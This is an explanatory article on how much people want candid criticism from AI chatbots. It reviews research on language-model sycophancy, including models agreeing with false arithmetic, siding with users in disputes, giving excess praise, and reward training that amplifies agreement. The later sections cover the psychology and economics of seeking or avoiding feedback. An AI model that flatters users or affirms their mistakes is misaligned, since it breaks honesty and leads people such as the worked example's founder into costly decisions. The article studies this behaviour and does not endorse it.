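# Demand for candid criticism from AI

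## What does it mean to want criticism from an AI?

Demand for candid criticism from AI is how much people want an AI system to tell them what is wrong with their work, plans, beliefs or conduct, and how far they act on that wish when they choose, use or pay for one. The subject comes up mainly in research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since the early 2020s, researchers have observed that these models often agree with their users, or praise them, more than the facts support. Developers say they want their models to do better. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, states in its guidelines that its models should give critical feedback when appropriate. It is less clear whether users want such feedback. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey about AI in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than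 any other value, but participants in several experiments have given higher ratings to an AI that took their side.

Suppose a woman who wants to sell weekly meal boxes shares her business plan with a chatbot, says she plans to leave her job next month, and asks for an opinion. The plan is well written and the recipes are good. But each box would sell for $40, while the ingredients cost $31 and delivery costs $14, so she would lose $5 on every box.

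The chatbot could reply that the plan is inspiring and that she should trust her instincts. It could praise the recipes, suggest a better logo and ignore the arithmetic. It could tell her in a friendly way that the recipes are good, but that each box loses $5 and she should fix this before she gives notice. It could make the same point in one cold sentence. Or it could tell her that most food businesses fail, that the market is crowded and that she is probably not cut out for this, without mentioning the $5 loss.

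Candid criticism is an accurate statement of what is wrong with a person's work, plan, belief or conduct, whether its tone is warm or blunt. Only the friendly warning and the cold sentence meet this definition, and they have the same content. A founder who dislikes the cold sentence may not mind learning about the $5, so an experiment that compares a warm flatterer with a cold critic cannot establish whether people disliked the criticism or the coldness.

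The gloomy reply sounds tougher than either, but it is merely contrarian because its objections don't depend on what is actually wrong with the plan. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a grading scheme. A language model first classifies each claim a user makes, for example as valid, invalid or contested, and then places the AI's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Failing to challenge a claim that needs correction counts as inappropriate agreement. Strongly challenging a valid claim is also an error, called inappropriate pushback.

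### How experimenters change an AI's manner

Most experiments in this field vary the AI's behaviour through a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a developer or researcher places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. The underlying model stays the same, so its manner should change but not its knowledge. The instructions can be very short. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked a chatbot for a friendly, concise conversation about a decision, and made a more sycophantic version by adding one line: "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide."

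What a study shows about demand for criticism depends heavily on how its critical chatbot was prompted. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real quarrel they had had with a chatbot. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People who preferred the approving version were rejecting a chatbot instructed to condemn them whatever they had done, so their preference is weak evidence about how they would have received fair criticism.

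Naveed and Fain came closer to candour. They told their "objective" chatbot to judge claims on their merits, to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, and to stay respectful. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) separated content from tone most fully in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They gave three chatbots the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. One affirmed the user's views, another laid out several perspectives without taking a side, and the third questioned the user and offered counterarguments.

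Many studies also include a baseline model, which has no added instruction to be more agreeable or more critical. This baseline is not neutral. On a standard set of opinion questions, Naveed and Fain found that their baseline agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, against 54.8% for the objective version. An experiment that compares a baseline with something more flattering therefore tests whether people want more agreement than they already get, but not whether they would prefer less.

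### Agreement, validation and flattery

Sycophancy here means an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 discussion by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who described sycophants as people who will do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". Later work used a narrower definition that is easier to test, in which a model matches its answers to the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. The word suggests a motive, which doesn't fit AI well. A human flatterer usually wants a promotion or a favour, but *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) argues that sycophancy in an AI comes from training data, training objectives and design choices.

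The plainest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user asserts that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, although anyone can check that the answer is 6.

An AI's validation of a user's conduct is harder to detect. Cheng and colleagues use the term "social sycophancy" for an AI affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI replies that the user did what was right for them. The AI contradicts the user's explicit claim but still tells them what they hoped to hear, so a test for agreement would miss it. To measure social sycophancy, the researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had ruled against the writer. On average, the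 11 models they tested sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Flattery is excessive praise, and it can occur with or without agreement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define praise as a positive evaluation of the person ("you're brilliant"), of the process ("you thought this through carefully") or of the outcome ("that's a strong argument"). An expression of sympathy, such as "I understand why you feel that way", evaluates nothing and does not count. They then subtract from the praise given the praise that the situation warrants:

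excess praise = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise)

A contribution warrants more praise the further it exceeds what one would expect from that person. It is kind to congratulate a small child on working out 5 + 5, but absurd to congratulate a mathematics professor on it. By this measure, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3% of its responses on chemistry questions and 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning. The meal-box plan falls somewhere in between, because its arithmetic has a right answer but its recipes and its author's prospects leave a lot of room for compliments.

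A single reply can take one of these forms without the others. A chatbot might call the founder a genius and then tell her about the $5, or endorse the plan without praising her. Conlon and Schwardmann scored their conversations separately for flattery, for agreement, and for the share of arguments that supported what the participant was already inclined to do. The share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of how the conversations affected people's decisions, and flattery was the worst. So people who like compliments may still want criticism, and their liking for compliments may be fairly harmless if they get the criticism anyway.

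Sycophancy is more common on some subjects than others. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. It flagged 9% of the conversations as sycophantic overall, but 25% of those about relationships. Figures like these measure the AI's behavior, but not whether users noticed or minded it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the existing ways of measuring sycophancy and found that researchers were not evaluating how people perceive it.

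### Three senses of "want"

Suppose the founder types "please be honest" before she uploads her plan. That is a stated preference, what a person says they want when asked. She then tries two chatbots. One cheers her on, the other points out that her business loses money on every sale, and she uses the first for the rest of the month. An observer would infer a revealed preference, what a person wants as judged by choices, use or payment. Now suppose she had first thought about what would happen if she quit her job for this business, and had picked a chatbot with that in mind. Her choice would express a reflective preference, what a person wants after considering the consequences, or when choosing for a later self.

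A choice reveals a taste for flattery only if the chooser can recognise flattery. This makes choices less reliable evidence here than they seem, though economists tend to trust them over words because "I want honesty" is an easy and flattering thing to say about oneself. In the research by Cheng and colleagues, participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot often described it as "objective" or "fair", at about the same rate as those who talked to the disapproving one. The founder may have gone back to the cheering chatbot because she wanted an accurate assessment and thought it had read her plan carefully and found it sound.

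Reflective preference avoids some of these problems, but it is hard to observe, and a person who looks back after the business has failed knows something she could not have known when she asked.

### What each measure of demand can show

The most common measure is a satisfaction rating. Participants talk to an AI and then score it, often from 1 to 7, for quality, trustworthiness or how satisfied they are. Ratings are easy to collect and capture the immediate reaction well. But participants may give a high score because they enjoyed the conversation or because they found it useful, and a single number does not show which. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore asked about usefulness and enjoyment in separate questions. Even then, a usefulness rating only measures what participants believe. The founder could sincerely give the encouraging reply full marks on the day she resigns. Participants also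 have nothing to compare the AI with when each of them sees only one version, as in Naveed and Fain's experiments.

In a side-by-side choice, people see two responses, or try several chatbots, and pick one. Their choices show which one they prefer, but not how strongly or why. Ibrahim and colleagues also asked people for their reasons. Those who picked the affirming chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

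People's preference for agreement also depends on the setting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at pairs of responses to moral and interpersonal claims that their grader had judged invalid. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers to their own questions, users preferred the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a dataset for which annotators in five countries compared responses as part of a study of diverse values, annotators preferred the more agreeable response 2.3 points less often. People voting on answers to their own questions may be doing something different from people asked to judge answers with values in mind.

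After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether a future conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one, and told them that the choice would take effect for a randomly chosen 1%. This gave participants a reason to answer truthfully, so it is better evidence than Cheng and colleagues' question about how likely participants would be to use the AI again for similar questions, which measured only intention. The stakes were still small, since the choice affected only a few minutes of chat. Some participants may also have chosen the "different" chatbot out of curiosity rather than dissatisfaction, because they did not know what it would be like.

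Willingness to pay for criticism is the most a person would pay to get it, and it is negative if they would pay to avoid it. In principle, it can show how much people care, including the founder who would pay not to hear about the $5. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to measure because a chatbot subscription also buys speed, memory, coding help and much else, and sometimes an employer is paying. Prices can be used to measure demand for criticism only when two offers differ in candour alone.

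Retention, the share of users who come back to a product after a given time, is useful because it records what people do over weeks in ordinary life. Companies can study it with an A/B test, in which they give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compare what the groups do. Random assignment lets them attribute a difference in return rates to the change in the product, but it doesn't explain why the change had that effect. Some people return out of habit or because their old conversations are stored there. Someone who received a decisive criticism may not need to come back, and would then count as a lost user.

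### From ratings to the model everyone gets

Ratings and choices also shape the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which scores responses so that the gap between two scores predicts which one people will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out what happens when raters lean towards agreement. Suppose that before this training a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing reply to the correcting one in 60% of comparisons. Suppose also that all agreeing replies get the same score, as do all correcting replies. Under the usual formula, the odds of agreement after training are the old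 odds multiplied by 1.5^β, where β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. With the raters' preferences unchanged, the model agrees 60% of the time when β = 1 and 88% of the time when β = 5.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI's answer. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than those that didn't. Selecting the top-scoring reply from larger batches increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

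How strongly raters favor agreeable responses is still disputed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that preferred responses were more agreeable than the alternatives by 10.6 points in one widely used dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, often in cases where the user was right. This evidence is compatible with a modest bias that training enlarges, but it is too weak to support the simple explanation that people reward flattery and models learn it. Companies do use users' ratings in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 ChatGPT update that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the company withdrew within days. Because developers pool these ratings across users, the founder who asks for honesty is talking to a model shaped partly by other people's ratings.

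## When do people ask other people for criticism?

Psychologists have studied for decades when people ask colleagues, teachers and friends for criticism. Much of this research builds on a 1983 account by the management researchers Susan Ashford and Larry Cummings. In their view, employees seek feedback instead of waiting for an annual review, and they weigh what they might learn against the drawbacks of asking. Finding the right person and moment takes effort. Asking can also make someone look insecure or incompetent, and the answer may hurt.

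Suppose the founder of the meal-box business has a former boss who once ran a restaurant and would spot the $5 loss within a minute. To get his opinion, she has to write to him after two years of silence, admit that she is unsure of a plan she has already announced to her friends, and risk hearing that it doesn't work. She is aware of these drawbacks, but she can't see the benefit of asking because she doesn't know about the loss. If she believes the plan is sound, she probably expects only a compliment, which may not seem worth the trouble.

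Psychologists also distinguish several motives for seeking feedback. People want accurate information about how good they are. They also want to feel good about themselves, a motive called self-enhancement, which draws them towards praise. A third motive, self-verification, is the wish for others to see us as we see ourselves, even when that view is unflattering. Self-enhancement and self-verification both lead people with a high opinion of themselves to seek praise, but the two motives conflict in people who think badly of themselves. Swann, Griffin and colleagues explain that one school of thought expected such people to prefer negative feedback because it is predictable, while another expected them to seek praise more than anyone else to make up for what they lacked.

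In *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989) found that participants with either high or low self-esteem preferred to hear about what they considered their strengths. When they asked about what they considered their weaknesses, however, they looked for unfavourable feedback. A man who thinks he is kind but shy, for example, might prefer to hear about his kindness but still distrust anyone who calls him outgoing.

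People who ask for criticism don't always want candid criticism. A woman who is convinced that she can't write may seek out a harsh reader because harsh comments seem accurate to her, even if her writing is good.

### People want more criticism than others give them

In surveys, most employees say they want criticism, but few say they get it. *Just Letting You Know* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 899 full-time employees in which 72% said critical feedback from managers would help their careers most and was currently lacking. In another survey, covering 53 countries, only 5% of employees believed their managers gave candid and critical feedback.

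Their own research explains part of this gap. In a pilot study, a survey administrator had food or lipstick on her face, and only 2.6% of the people she approached told her. The researchers then ran five experiments with 1,984 participants to test whether people realise how much others want such feedback. In one, they described ten situations, from having a stain on one's shirt to being rude to colleagues. Some participants said how much they would want feedback, and others guessed how much another person would want it. The guesses were too low by about half a standard deviation, according to an earlier poster by Abi-Esber and colleagues (2020). The difference was larger for more consequential problems, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Give More Feedback*.

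Participants also underestimated how much others wanted feedback when they recalled real occasions and when they gave feedback to close friends over Zoom. Their main mistake was to underrate how useful the other person would find the feedback. They guessed better after imagining themselves in the other person's position, or imagining that someone else would give the feedback, but they still guessed too low. In the last experiment, participants prepared for a public-speaking contest with money at stake, and speakers who did not receive as much constructive feedback improved less.

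The researchers chose to study faults that the person receiving the feedback didn't know about, could fix and would benefit from fixing. Such feedback is clearly candid criticism, but it is also an easy kind to want, because a fault like lipstick on the teeth doesn't reflect on someone's talent.

Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, is one of the paper's four authors. In 2023, three other researchers published evidence of alleged data fraud in four studies that she had led, as Behavioral Scientist reported in *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research*. Gino denies the allegations, and none of the four studies is from the feedback paper. Her co-authors stated on the *Living #5* page of Many Co-Authors in November 2023 that she had not collected or analysed data for any of the paper's experiments. They had also located the raw data for every study, and they found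 no problem in their audit that would change the results. Many Co-Authors does not vet these statements, but the data are public, so there is no particular reason to discount the findings.

People also expect honest conversations to go worse than they do. For *You can handle the truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) asked some participants to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days, and others to focus on being kind or on being conscious of how they communicated. In a laboratory experiment, people discussed personal and potentially difficult questions with someone close to them. In a third, they gave someone close to them honest negative feedback. In all three experiments, honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer to others than they had expected. Listeners also took it better than the speakers had feared, according to Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth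 (more than you think)*.

These results apply most directly to people who already like each other and can choose their words. Levine and Cohen also defined honesty as speaking in line with one's own beliefs, thoughts and feelings, so a critic who is honest in this sense may still be wrong.

It is also reasonable to worry about giving criticism, because people can be glad of the information and still think less of whoever supplied it. In eleven experiments by Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu, people tended to dislike whoever gave them bad news, even when that person was not to blame for it, according to the abstract reprinted in National Affairs.

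*Holistic feedback approach with video and peer discussion under teacher supervision* (Hunukumbure, Smith and Das, 2017) reports interviews with seven medical students in London who had watched videos of one another's practice exams. All seven wanted constructive feedback, but some mainly praised their classmates for fear of upsetting them. One student who found it hard to be honest with others was frustrated at not getting useful criticism herself. When people hold back like this, the shortage of criticism in ordinary life is poor evidence that nobody wants it.

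### Employees who drop their critics

How people act after receiving criticism is a harder test of whether they want it. *Shopping for Confirmation* (Green, Gino and Staats, 2016) followed about 250 employees of a food-processing company in the western United States. Every December from 2012 to 2014, they rated themselves and their colleagues, and every January they named the colleagues in their network. Employees were more likely to drop a colleague from their network the next year if that colleague had rated them lower than they rated themselves. Those who couldn't drop the colleague because their job required them to work together tended to form new ties with people who had little connection to their usual circle. Employees who sought new contacts in this way performed worse over the following year.

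Escaping criticism may hurt people's performance, but the company did not assign the ratings at random, so declining work could also explain this pattern. An employee whose work was already getting worse might receive low ratings, fall out with close colleagues and perform badly the next year.

In one experiment, 305 students each wrote a short story and rated its creativity from 1 to 10. Each student then received a partner's review with a score two points above or below their own. Later, in a team trivia task, 70.1% of the students who had received a higher score than their own sought the partner's advice, compared with 56.2% of those who had received a lower one. Students found the lower score more threatening, and in the researchers' analysis, this sense of threat accounted for the difference in how often they sought advice.

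The higher score was flattering, so the first experiment could not separate a dislike of criticism from a liking for flattery. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the higher score with one equal to the student's own and found the same pattern. A more serious limitation is that the partner's score depended only on the student's own score. A student who rated a good story fairly therefore received an unfairly low score and had some reason to doubt the partner's judgement. More than half of the students who received the low score still wanted the partner's advice.

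Gino also co-authored this study. Like the other paper, it is not among the four in which the three researchers alleged fraud, but the audit of that paper does not cover this study. The results come from a conference poster. They plausibly illustrate how people might avoid their critics, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments on underestimated demand.

### When avoiding criticism is reasonable

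Avoiding feedback does not always harm employees, because feedback often fails to help. In 1996, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis of 607 comparisons and 23,663 observations. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to lift an average performer above about 66% of people who had received none, but it lowered performance in more than a third of the comparisons. Whether the feedback was praise or criticism did not fully explain the difference. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback works less well the more it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. For example, a comment about a wrong price keeps a founder thinking about the price, whereas a comment about whether she is cut out for business makes her think about herself.

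A later analysis, *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (2020) by Benedikt Wisniewski, Klaus Zierer and John Hattie, pooled 994 results on student learning and found a similar average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations, again with large differences between studies. Both analyses show that people can't assume feedback will help. However, they include many kinds of feedback, some of it vague or badly delivered, so they don't show how often accurate criticism does harm.

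Some accurate criticism is also of little use. In *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, Le and Chopik (2025) argue that telling someone that you dislike their gift or that their cooking is bad can damage a relationship by causing needless hurt, and that a kind lie may sometimes protect it. The usefulness of criticism depends largely on what the listener can do next. A man who cooks for his family every night might well want to know that he oversalts the soup, but a guest who mentions it after dinner mostly embarrasses him.

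Asking for criticism can also affect a person's career. Song, Shen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 newly graduated nurses at four Chinese hospitals for *Discovering shine through feedback seeking*. The nurses thought that feedback would help them improve and keep patients safe, but one said that negative feedback could affect whether a good department chose them. A nurse who asks a supervisor about her weaknesses may be pointing them out to the person who decides her next post.

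### What makes people readier to ask

Experience is one of the better-studied influences on whether people seek criticism. In *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011) asked 87 American students of French to rate two kinds of instructor from 1 to 7, one who would focus on what students did well and one who would focus on their mistakes and how to fix them. Advanced students preferred the instructor who focused on mistakes, by 5.45 to 4.25. Beginners rated the two about equally, at 4.92 and 4.96.

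In the next experiment, students listed what they did for the environment, then chose whether to hear a consultant comment on their effective or their ineffective actions. Among students who regularly attended environmental groups, 92% chose the ineffective actions, compared with 74% of students who belonged to no such group.

People who join environmental groups may differ from others in many ways, so Finkelstein and Fishbach also changed how experienced people felt. They asked 73 women how often they had manicures, pedicures or painted their nails. For half of them, the lowest possible answer was "less than twice a month", so most chose answers near the bottom of the scale and felt like novices. For the others, the lowest answer was less than once every two years, so the same habits fell near the top and made them feel like experts. All the women in the second group then chose to hear how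 they could improve their nail care, compared with 74% of the first. The two groups had about the same actual experience, so feeling like an expert was enough to make women more likely to choose criticism.

People's interest in criticism can grow within minutes. When 26 students who knew no German typed six short German passages, the share who chose to hear how they could improve rose from half after the first passage to 82% after the last.

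Finkelstein and Fishbach attribute this to what people want to find out. A novice is still deciding whether the goal is worthwhile and within reach, and praise suggests that it is. Someone more experienced has settled that question and wants to know whether they are improving fast enough. The researchers tested this with 232 people in a longer version of the typing task. Beginners typed more words correctly after praise than after criticism (19.1 against 17.3), while people near the end did better after criticism (16.2 against 14.5). The explanation doesn't fully account for the 82% who asked how to improve, because they had no passages left to type and so can't have wanted the answer to motivate them in that task.

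Most novices in the environmental and nail-care experiments also chose criticism, though it may have done little to motivate them. Two weeks after students chose which kind of environmental feedback they wanted, the researchers randomly gave them praise or criticism and asked how much of a possible $25 prize they would donate to Greenpeace. Novices offered an average of $8.31 after praise and $1.24 after criticism, while experienced environmentalists offered $2.92 after praise and $8.53 after criticism. The pattern was similar whether or not people received the kind of feedback they had asked for. Beginners who sincerely ask for criticism may therefore still find it discouraging. However, donations measure enthusiasm, and some novices may still have learned from the criticism how to sort their recycling.

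Commitment to a goal often comes with experience, but a person can have one without the other. Fishbach told Marketplace (2013) that commitment means liking a goal, finding it important and feeling that one absolutely has to pursue it. The meal-box founder is a beginner in business, but she is about to give up her salary for it. She should want encouragement if experience matters most, but she should want to hear about the $5 if commitment matters most. In earlier research that Finkelstein and Fishbach describe, committed supporters of a charity gave more when they read how much money it still needed, while uncommitted people gave more when they read how much it had already raised. This finding favours the second prediction, though it concerns how people respond to news about a goal, not whether they ask for it.

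People also seem to want criticism more when they can fix the fault, although the evidence is mostly indirect. In Finkelstein and Fishbach's experiments, the critical option usually came with advice on how to improve, while the positive option only told people what they were doing well. Some participants may have chosen the critical option for the advice. Abi-Esber and colleagues studied only faults that people could correct. In the story-writing experiment, students who had received a low score for creativity, which many people regard as a talent, were less inclined to go back to their critic. The same distinction may matter in experiments where people pay to avoid a test result, since they often can't do much about what the test measures.

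People ask for more feedback when nobody is watching. In *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize*, Ashford and Northcraft (1992) had 67 students play a manager answering ten office memos on a computer. After each answer, a student could ask the computer for comments. Students working alone asked 6.5 times on average. With two observers in the room, students asked 4.8 times, or 3.8 times if they believed the observers were judging what kind of person they were. The observers could see that a student had asked but not what the comments said, so the students were reluctant to be seen wanting feedback, rather than afraid of being criticized in public. They also reported being more nervous about asking when others were present.

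Students who heard beforehand that a typical participant had asked for comments nine times out of ten made far more requests than students who heard that one request was typical. But an audience still discouraged them from asking, apparently because they felt that asking looks weak even when they knew it was common.

For some people, this fear is misplaced. In a second study, 312 managers at a college read about a colleague called Bob who came to them the day after giving a presentation. Some read that he wanted feedback on his performance, others that he wanted a copy of an article. When Bob had an excellent record, asking for feedback improved the managers' impression of him. Average performers, who may have more to learn, might not get the same benefit. When people ask a computer for feedback, no manager is judging them for asking, although they may have other reasons to resist criticism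 from a machine.

People are also more willing to hear about their weaknesses when they feel secure. In *Reconciling Competing Motives in Self-Evaluation*, Trope and Neter (1994) found that people who had just succeeded at something became more interested in negative feedback on an unrelated matter. A good mood had a similar effect. They suggest that good experiences make people feel able to cope with the discomfort. Green and colleagues report that participants who had a chance to affirm their own worth before they received a low rating did not find it threatening and did not turn away from the person who gave it.

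In a third experiment, Trope and Neter let participants read about their past successes while they waited for new feedback. When participants had to receive the feedback, they spent longer reading about their successes the worse they expected it to be, perhaps to steady themselves. When they could decline it, reading time also rose as expectations worsened, but it fell again among those who expected the worst, perhaps because they had already decided to decline. If so, a founder with mild doubts about her prices may be more likely to ask her old boss about them than one with serious doubts.

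## Why would anyone pay to avoid accurate bad news?

A standard result in economics is that free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off. The founder who dreads her old boss's opinion could ask for it and then ignore it, and if he gives her a reason to do something better, she gains. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) point out in their research review, *Information Avoidance*, that by this reasoning nobody should go out of their way to avoid accurate information unless ignorance gives them a strategic advantage. A union leader, for instance, may prefer not to know whether workers would accept management's first offer, because not knowing lets him bargain more credibly for a better one.

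The result assumes that people value information only for what it helps them do. The founder can disregard her boss's advice when she decides whether to resign, but she will still know that he thinks her plan is bad. If she enjoys thinking that she has good business sense, his opinion may leave her feeling worse even if it saves her money. Economists represent this by including beliefs directly in a person's utility, alongside money and other outcomes.

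### What a critic is worth

Once beliefs count, a person's demand for a piece of criticism has three parts:

demand = instrumental value − expected ego cost − price

A person's willingness to pay for candid criticism is its instrumental value minus its expected ego cost. Instrumental value is the expected gain from the better decisions the criticism allows. Ego cost is the displeasure of learning something bad about oneself, apart from any effect on decisions, and expected ego cost is that displeasure multiplied by the chance of hearing the bad news. When expected ego cost exceeds instrumental value, willingness to pay is negative, which means the person would pay to avoid the criticism. The price of criticism includes time and awkwardness as well as money, so it is high for a letter to a former boss and close to zero for one more question to a chatbot.

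Suppose a man is about to put $300 into a stall at a craft fair, and there is a 40% chance that his plan has a fatal flaw and will lose him the money. He can show the plan to a critic who finds a real flaw 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The chance that he hears bad news is 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%, so the instrumental value of the critic's opinion is 0.3 × $300 = $90. If bad news would hurt him as much as losing $200, the expected hurt is equivalent to losing 0.3 × $200 = $60, and he would pay up to $30 for the opinion.

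Now suppose the same man has finished a poem that he doesn't intend to revise or publish. No decision depends on the critic's verdict, so its instrumental value is zero. If a bad verdict is as likely as before and would hurt as much, he would pay $60 to avoid it.

A better critic would not necessarily be more welcome. A critic who caught every fatal flaw would be more likely to give the man bad news about both the stall and the poem. The man would pay $80 to avoid an opinion on the poem. He would pay $40 for one on the stall, but only because the $300 it could save him is greater than the hurt, which he counts as a $200 loss.

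False alarms reduce demand in two ways. Suppose a sound plan would earn him $250, and the critic also condemns one sound plan in five. There is then a 12% chance that he gives up a sound plan, which lowers the instrumental value from $90 to $60. He also hears bad news 42% of the time instead of 30%, which raises the expected ego cost to $84. He would now pay $24 to avoid the critic, even though most of the plans the critic condemns are flawed.

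The $90 also depends on what the man would do without advice. If a sound plan would earn only $100, the stall would lose money on average, and he should drop it even without advice. The critic could then help only by telling him the plan is sound, and the opinion would be worth $30 before subtracting anything for his hurt pride.

The example's ego cost of $60 assumes that a clean report gives the man no pleasure. But when the critic finds nothing, his confidence that his plan is sound should rise from 60% to about 86%, and he may enjoy that. *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice* (Köszegi, 2006) notes that new information does not change a rational person's beliefs on average, because the possible rises and falls balance out. If every percentage point of confidence were worth the same to the man, the expected pleasure of a clean report would cancel the expected pain of a bad one,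 and his ego cost would be zero. He has an ego cost only if losing confidence hurts more than gaining the same amount pleases. If each point gained pleased him half as much as each point lost hurt, the ego cost would be $30 and he would pay up to $60 for the opinion on the stall.

### Experiments on intelligence and looks

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, tested whether people avoid accurate news about themselves. Participants either took an IQ test or had other participants rate their attractiveness. Each then received private feedback on some of the questions or ratings, which hinted at the full result, and could choose whether to get that result. Participants whose hint was worse than they had expected were less likely to want the full result, and some were willing to pay to avoid it. In a neutral control, whether the hint was good or bad made no difference to how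 much people wanted to know.

Finding out what a person would really pay is difficult because buyers have a reason to name a low figure. Economists therefore often ask participants for their highest price and then draw a price at random. Participants who named at least the random price pay that price and get the information, and the others get nothing. Their figure decides whether they buy but not how much they pay, so they do best to name their true value. That value can be negative. The man with the poem should answer −$60, which means he will hear the verdict only if someone pays him at least $60.

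Researchers can also offer a fixed payment and count who turns it down. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff that Golman and colleagues describe, participants could learn whether they carried either of two incurable herpes viruses. For the first virus, 5% were willing to give up $10 to avoid the result. For the second, which is sexually transmitted and which most participants considered more serious, 16% were. Some of the others might have given up a smaller sum. The displeasure was presumably more about health and stigma than about ability, so the experiment is evidence that beliefs can hurt, but it doesn't measure how much it hurts to think less of one's own ability.

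Eil and Rao's experiment is closer to criticism, but it resembles the poem example more than the stall example. People can do little about their IQ or looks, so the news has little practical value to weigh against the hurt. The results are good evidence that bad news hurts people's egos, and that some people will pay to avoid it. They don't show that people would turn down criticism that could save them $300.

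### People who hear bad news and discount it

The $90 figure also depends on the man believing the critic and dropping the plan. In their models, economists usually assume that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Under this rule, it should not matter whether the evidence is pleasant. Barron's *Belief updating* places Eil and Rao's experiment in a line of research that tests this assumption.

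In that experiment, participants also predicted their final results and earned money for accuracy. Those with good hints raised their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Those with bad hints did not lower theirs as much, and their revisions were much less predictable. *Managing Self-Confidence* (Möbius et al., 2022) found a similar bias in people's beliefs about their own abilities. Participants gave positive feedback much more weight than negative feedback and changed their minds too little in response to both. These biases were much weaker in a control experiment where participants had no ego at stake.

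Other evidence casts doubt on the role of ego. Coutts found no difference in how people responded to news about themselves, news that affected their finances and news about neutral events. People updated their beliefs unevenly even about events in which they had no stake, which a wish to protect their self-image can't explain. These conflicting findings leave it uncertain whether people discount criticism because it hurts. They have less bearing on whether people avoid criticism, since a person may dislike bad news and still believe it.

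If people discount criticism, it becomes less useful to them. Suppose the man with the stall would dismiss half of the critic's accurate objections. The opinion would then be worth $45 to him instead of $90, and if the objections he dismissed still hurt just as much, he would pay $15 to avoid the critic. But an objection he can easily dismiss probably hurts less, so he may be willing to pay less than that, or nothing.

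### Why a good self-image makes people stop asking

Köszegi's model helps explain who avoids information about themselves and when. A person chooses between a safe option and an ambitious one, such as working in a record shop or owning one. The ambitious option makes financial sense only for someone with enough ability. In each period, the person's utility is

w × u + x

where x is the money earned, u is "ego utility" and w is how much the person cares about it. In the basic model, u is 1 if the person believes they are good enough for the ambitious option to make sense, and 0 otherwise. Before choosing, they can collect as much free information about their ability as they like, and they interpret all of it correctly.

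In this model, people with a low opinion of themselves keep asking for feedback. More information might help them choose well, and their ego utility is already zero, so it can only rise. People who think they are good enough could lose ego utility, so they may stop asking even though another opinion would be useful.

As a result, too many people end up thinking they are good enough, even though nobody has reasoned badly. Suppose 80 people want to open shops, half of them have the ability, and each starts out thinking their chances are even. They ask one adviser after another, each of whom is right 80% of the time, and stop as soon as they think they are more likely than not to have the ability. All 40 who have it eventually reach that point. So do 10 of the 40 who lack it, because early advisers happened to encourage them. These 50 people each believe there is an 80% chance that they are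 good enough, which is accurate because 40 of them are, but 10 more people are hopeful than have the ability.

Köszegi also proves that people with ego utility prefer to receive the same information in smaller pieces, because they can stop once they like what they have heard. A chatbot conversation lets them do this, unlike a single written report.

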